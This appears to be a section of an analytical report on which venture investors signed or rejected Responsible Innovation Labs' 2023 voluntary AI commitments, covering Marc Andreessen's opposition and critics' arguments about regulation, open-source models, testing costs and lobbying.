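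The project covers venture investors in general, so it can't show whether RIL's signatories kept their commitments. A sector-wide survey could show that only if it asked firms whether they had signed and compared signatories' answers with those of other firms. The institute also promoted a summit on responsible AI investment by citing the more than $4 trillion in capital that participants represented. RIL had already recognized that this kind of figure reflects who was invited and doesn't measure what they did afterwards.

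## Which prominent investors stayed out, and why

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the only prominent investor on record as refusing the commitments. No report of a signatory withdrawing has turned up. Several other well-known firms are missing from Taneja's list of 21, but he named fewer than half of the organizations that had signed by launch day. Without the full list, nobody outside RIL can tell whether a missing firm stayed out without giving a reason or signed and wasn't named.

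### "Absolutely not"

When RIL published the commitments in November 2023, Andreessen reposted an announcement of them on X with the words "Absolutely not", Government Technology reported. He posted under his own name, but his firm was very unlikely to sign after that.

The post gave no reasons, though Andreessen had written a good deal about regulation that year. In June he warned of chief executives who would profit from rules that created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", according to Fortune (2023). Under this argument, known as regulatory capture, costly rules hurt small companies more than large ones, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff and may even lobby for the rules. Confino reported that RIL claimed to share this worry and focused on startups partly because of it.

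Andreessen went further in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", posted four weeks before RIL's launch. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as a bolder attack on technology regulation than Silicon Valley had heard in years. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that he was also averse to informal regulation, which would include a voluntary pledge. He argued that AI could prevent many common causes of death "if we let it", so slowing it down would also lead to deaths. This argument is strong for a medical tool that works but much weaker for an untested one, and it hardly applies to software that screens job applicants.

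The manifesto also listed enemies. In the passage Amnesty International quoted, Andreessen complained of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "stakeholder capitalism", "tech ethics" and "risk management". General Catalyst had described itself in similar terms in 2022, when it promoted its vision of a "stakeholder-aligned enterprise". Andreessen had therefore rejected much of the thinking behind the commitments before RIL published them.

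Earlier in 2023 he had signed another statement about AI, along with Paul Graham of Y Combinator and Reid Hoffman of Greylock. It supported Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to build on. The statement praised "responsible and open innovation", so he evidently did not object to the word "responsible".

In December 2023 Andreessen's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, announced that their firm would donate to politicians who shared its aims for technology. He called the firm "non-partisan, one-issue voters", Axios reported in *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*. The firm still accepted some regulation, and Horowitz asked for clear rules against bad actors in the crypto industry. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023), who studies digital politics, saw nothing new in a company funding candidates who help its investments, and suspected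 that the firm objected to regulatory capture only when someone else benefited. Nothing suggests that RIL's pledge prompted the donations, but the announcement came a month after Andreessen's post and shows that the firm had its own plan for dealing with Washington.

The dispute with Taneja went beyond the pledge. In March 2024 The Information published Kate Clark's profile of him, "The Startup Investor Who Earned Andreessen's Ire". Clark wrote that his strategy of tying profit to purpose had drawn "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture capitalists. The Information also named Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, among his opponents, and described the dispute as being over how the whole industry should work.

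### Large investors with no recorded decision

No source records a decision by Sequoia, Founders Fund, Lightspeed or Y Combinator on whether to sign. Thiel's quarrel with Taneja made Founders Fund unlikely to sign, but there is no evidence that RIL asked the firm or that the firm refused.

All four were among the twelve investors that ignored Amnesty's letters about human rights. Insight Partners and General Catalyst also ignored the letters but signed the commitments, so ignoring them doesn't indicate how an investor felt about RIL.

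Their absence from Taneja's list is only slightly more informative. He wanted to impress readers, so he would probably have mentioned Sequoia if it had signed by then and agreed to be named. But some early signatories had asked to remain anonymous, and others signed after the launch. More than 30 of the venture firms that eventually signed remain unidentified.

Y Combinator did sign a looser statement, SV Angel's *Build AI for a Better Future*, which the investor Ron Conway and his firm released on 4 March 2024, according to TechTarget. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Google and Meta, accept collective responsibility for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks, but they do not promise to test or document products, or to ask others to do so. TechTarget criticized the letter for lacking practical steps. Y Combinator was therefore willing to acknowledge AI's risks in public, but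 it is unknown whether it would have accepted RIL's more specific requests.

### RIL members missing from the known signatories

Only five of the forty organizations that had joined RIL under its general charter by June 2022 are on Taneja's list of 21. The other 35 include Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital, Bessemer Venture Partners, CRV, DCVC, Norwest and Sapphire Ventures. Their absence from the list doesn't establish that they rejected RIL's AI commitments.

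Any of the 35 may have signed even though Taneja did not name them. Some may have lost interest in RIL by then, and a climate investor such as Galvanize may have thought an AI pledge had little to do with its work. Others may have read the text and declined to sign.

The comparison can be misleading. Grammarly, for example, is also missing from the 21, but it joined RIL in 2022 and its chief executive helped draft the commitments, so it seems unlikely to have refused to sign them.

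Khosla Ventures also stayed out, but its founder, Vinod Khosla, was plainly not following Andreessen's lead on AI. The two men argued publicly in March 2024 over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, though Fortune (2024) suggested that both might see the argument as useful publicity. Khosla Ventures and DCVC also signed the SV Angel letter, so neither firm objected to AI pledges in general.

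### Does a voluntary pledge invite regulation?

Much of the criticism on X was that the pledge might lead to binding rules. A startup might start keeping a record of its tests because an investor asked for one. A legislator drafting a bill could then use the pledge's wording, since the industry had already accepted it. The record would become compulsory, and a small company that failed to keep it could be fined.

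Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners replied that the pledge was "not regulation". That was true of the text in 2023, but it didn't address whether regulation might follow. Critics had some reason to worry, because a Commerce official, speaking to Axios, and Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital had both linked the pledge to future regulation.

Farshchi thought this was a good reason to take part. In Venture Daily he compared AI investors to Henry Ford, who, before building factories, would have wanted to know whether cars could use public roads. In his view, investors about to spend heavily on AI needed to know where the government stood.

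Taneja made a similar case when he announced the signatories. He thought President Biden's executive order consisted largely of reporting requirements but could develop into rules that slowed American companies down. He thought Silicon Valley, which had mostly denounced the order, would do better to work with officials. PYMNTS reported that he answered his critics the day after the launch by stressing the difference between a company's internal governance and regulation. He also spoke of the need to avoid excessive rules like some of those proposed in the EU.

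The disagreement depends on whether regulation was coming anyway. If strict rules were coming, startups were better off with commitments written for companies their size, and a record of voluntary effort might have persuaded officials to ask for less. If no rules were coming, the pledge could only make them more likely.

A later case suggests that open opposition can also work. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who had campaigned against the bill, said he had been "driving the conversation", according to Fortune (2024). He added that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias and should leave that role to academics and technologists. The veto weakens the claim that investors had to cooperate to avoid stricter rules, though one case doesn't prove that Taneja's approach was wrong.

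### Open-source models

Some people in the AI field canceled meetings with venture firms because they thought such pledges "endanger open-source AI research", PYMNTS reported. None of the five commitments forbids companies from releasing open models. But RIL's protocol suggests monitoring a system for errors and restricting uses outside its stated purpose, and both are hard for a developer to do well once other people run copies on their own computers. A strict reading of the protocol would therefore favor companies that keep their models closed.

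Taneja replied that open source was important for competition and security and should be preserved. He also wanted to keep the best technology out of "anti-democratic hands", which is difficult if anyone can download it. He did not explain how investors should choose when the two aims conflict.

### Vague definitions and the cost of testing

Critics complained that the commitments were too vague and asked for too much. The newsletter Ben's Bites objected to their "vague definitions" and "limiting approach to testing and auditing".

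Loose wording is reasonable in a guide for companies at very different stages, but it makes for a poor promise.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.AI, objected to RIL asking companies to test in order to "ensure" product safety. He said that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, and that trying to do so would probably make it less safe. He was right that "ensure" was too strong, because people can ask such a model for almost anything and no set of tests covers every request. Asking companies to "test for known risks" would have avoided most of the problem. His objection matters less for a startup with a narrower product. A company that sells hiring software can check whether its tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and fix the tool if it does.

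Testing takes up a larger share of a small company's resources. If one of five engineers spends two weeks on it each quarter, that takes about 3 per cent of the company's engineering time, compared with about 0.03 per cent at a company with 500 engineers. Lowenstein Sandler expected signatories to make startups spend more on explaining their products as well as building them, and thought signatories might push other investors to adopt similar practices. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* warned that the push for responsible AI might hold back innovation.

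Bansal told Axios that the methods large companies use were impractical for early-stage startups, and that RIL had written its protocol for that reason. He also argued that it is more efficient to build in safeguards from the start and that trust helps a company grow. Farshchi agreed that people would adopt AI more widely if they felt comfortable with it. The argument about growth is plausible for a startup selling to hospitals or banks, which are likely to ask about safety anyway, but testing may not increase sales for a startup whose customers never ask.

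The vague wording reduces the burden on companies, because each can decide how much to test. But it also lets investors fill the gaps with their own demands, so a founder who pitches to four signatories could receive four different questionnaires. That would be worse for her than one strict but predictable set. RIL's protocol could have solved this if signatories had agreed to use it as their common list, but they did not.

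Others on X thought that venture firms were not equipped to audit AI models, and that the text focused too much on risks to the firms and their limited partners. The first complaint is based on a misunderstanding, since investors promised only to ask about testing that the startups do. Even so, an investor who can't judge the answer gains little by asking. The second complaint is stronger, because investors can easily overlook a harm that never costs them money, such as a biased tool that customers keep buying.

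### A bid for favor in Washington

Some critics saw the pledge as a way to please politicians, and Ben's Bites conceded that this might be true. RIL had launched it alongside the commerce secretary, and Taneja had been a guest at the White House's reception for India's prime minister that June.

Taneja openly wanted to work with the government. He answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying he wanted officials to hear from founders at every stage, "rather than just companies with massive resources and DC presence". This is a fair reply if the founders get to speak for themselves, as a few did in RIL's working group.

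Andreessen's firm also wanted a say in how Washington treated AI, but it used different methods. In October 2023, Axios described Andreessen as having the ear of the Senate majority leader, and by December his firm was planning its donations.

### Should founders avoid the signatories?

A crypto executive welcomed the list as a guide to whose money to refuse, and Ben's Bites described similar jokes about investors to avoid. The investor Balaji Srinivasan responded that Taneja and the firms on the list were respected and did good work. That is a reason to take their money, but it doesn't answer any of the objections to the pledge.

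There is no evidence that any signatory lost a deal because of the boycott. PYMNTS did not report how many meetings people canceled, and the number of venture firms that had signed rose from about 35 to more than 50 after the mockery on X. Still, firms worried about losing founders would have had good reason to wait before signing.

Axios pointed out that venture capitalists advertise their firms whenever they declare their values. Signing could appeal to founders whose customers care about safety, while refusing with "Absolutely not" could appeal to founders who want to release a product without many questions. If founders chose their investors this way, the firms least likely to ask about testing would fund the startups that most need to be asked.
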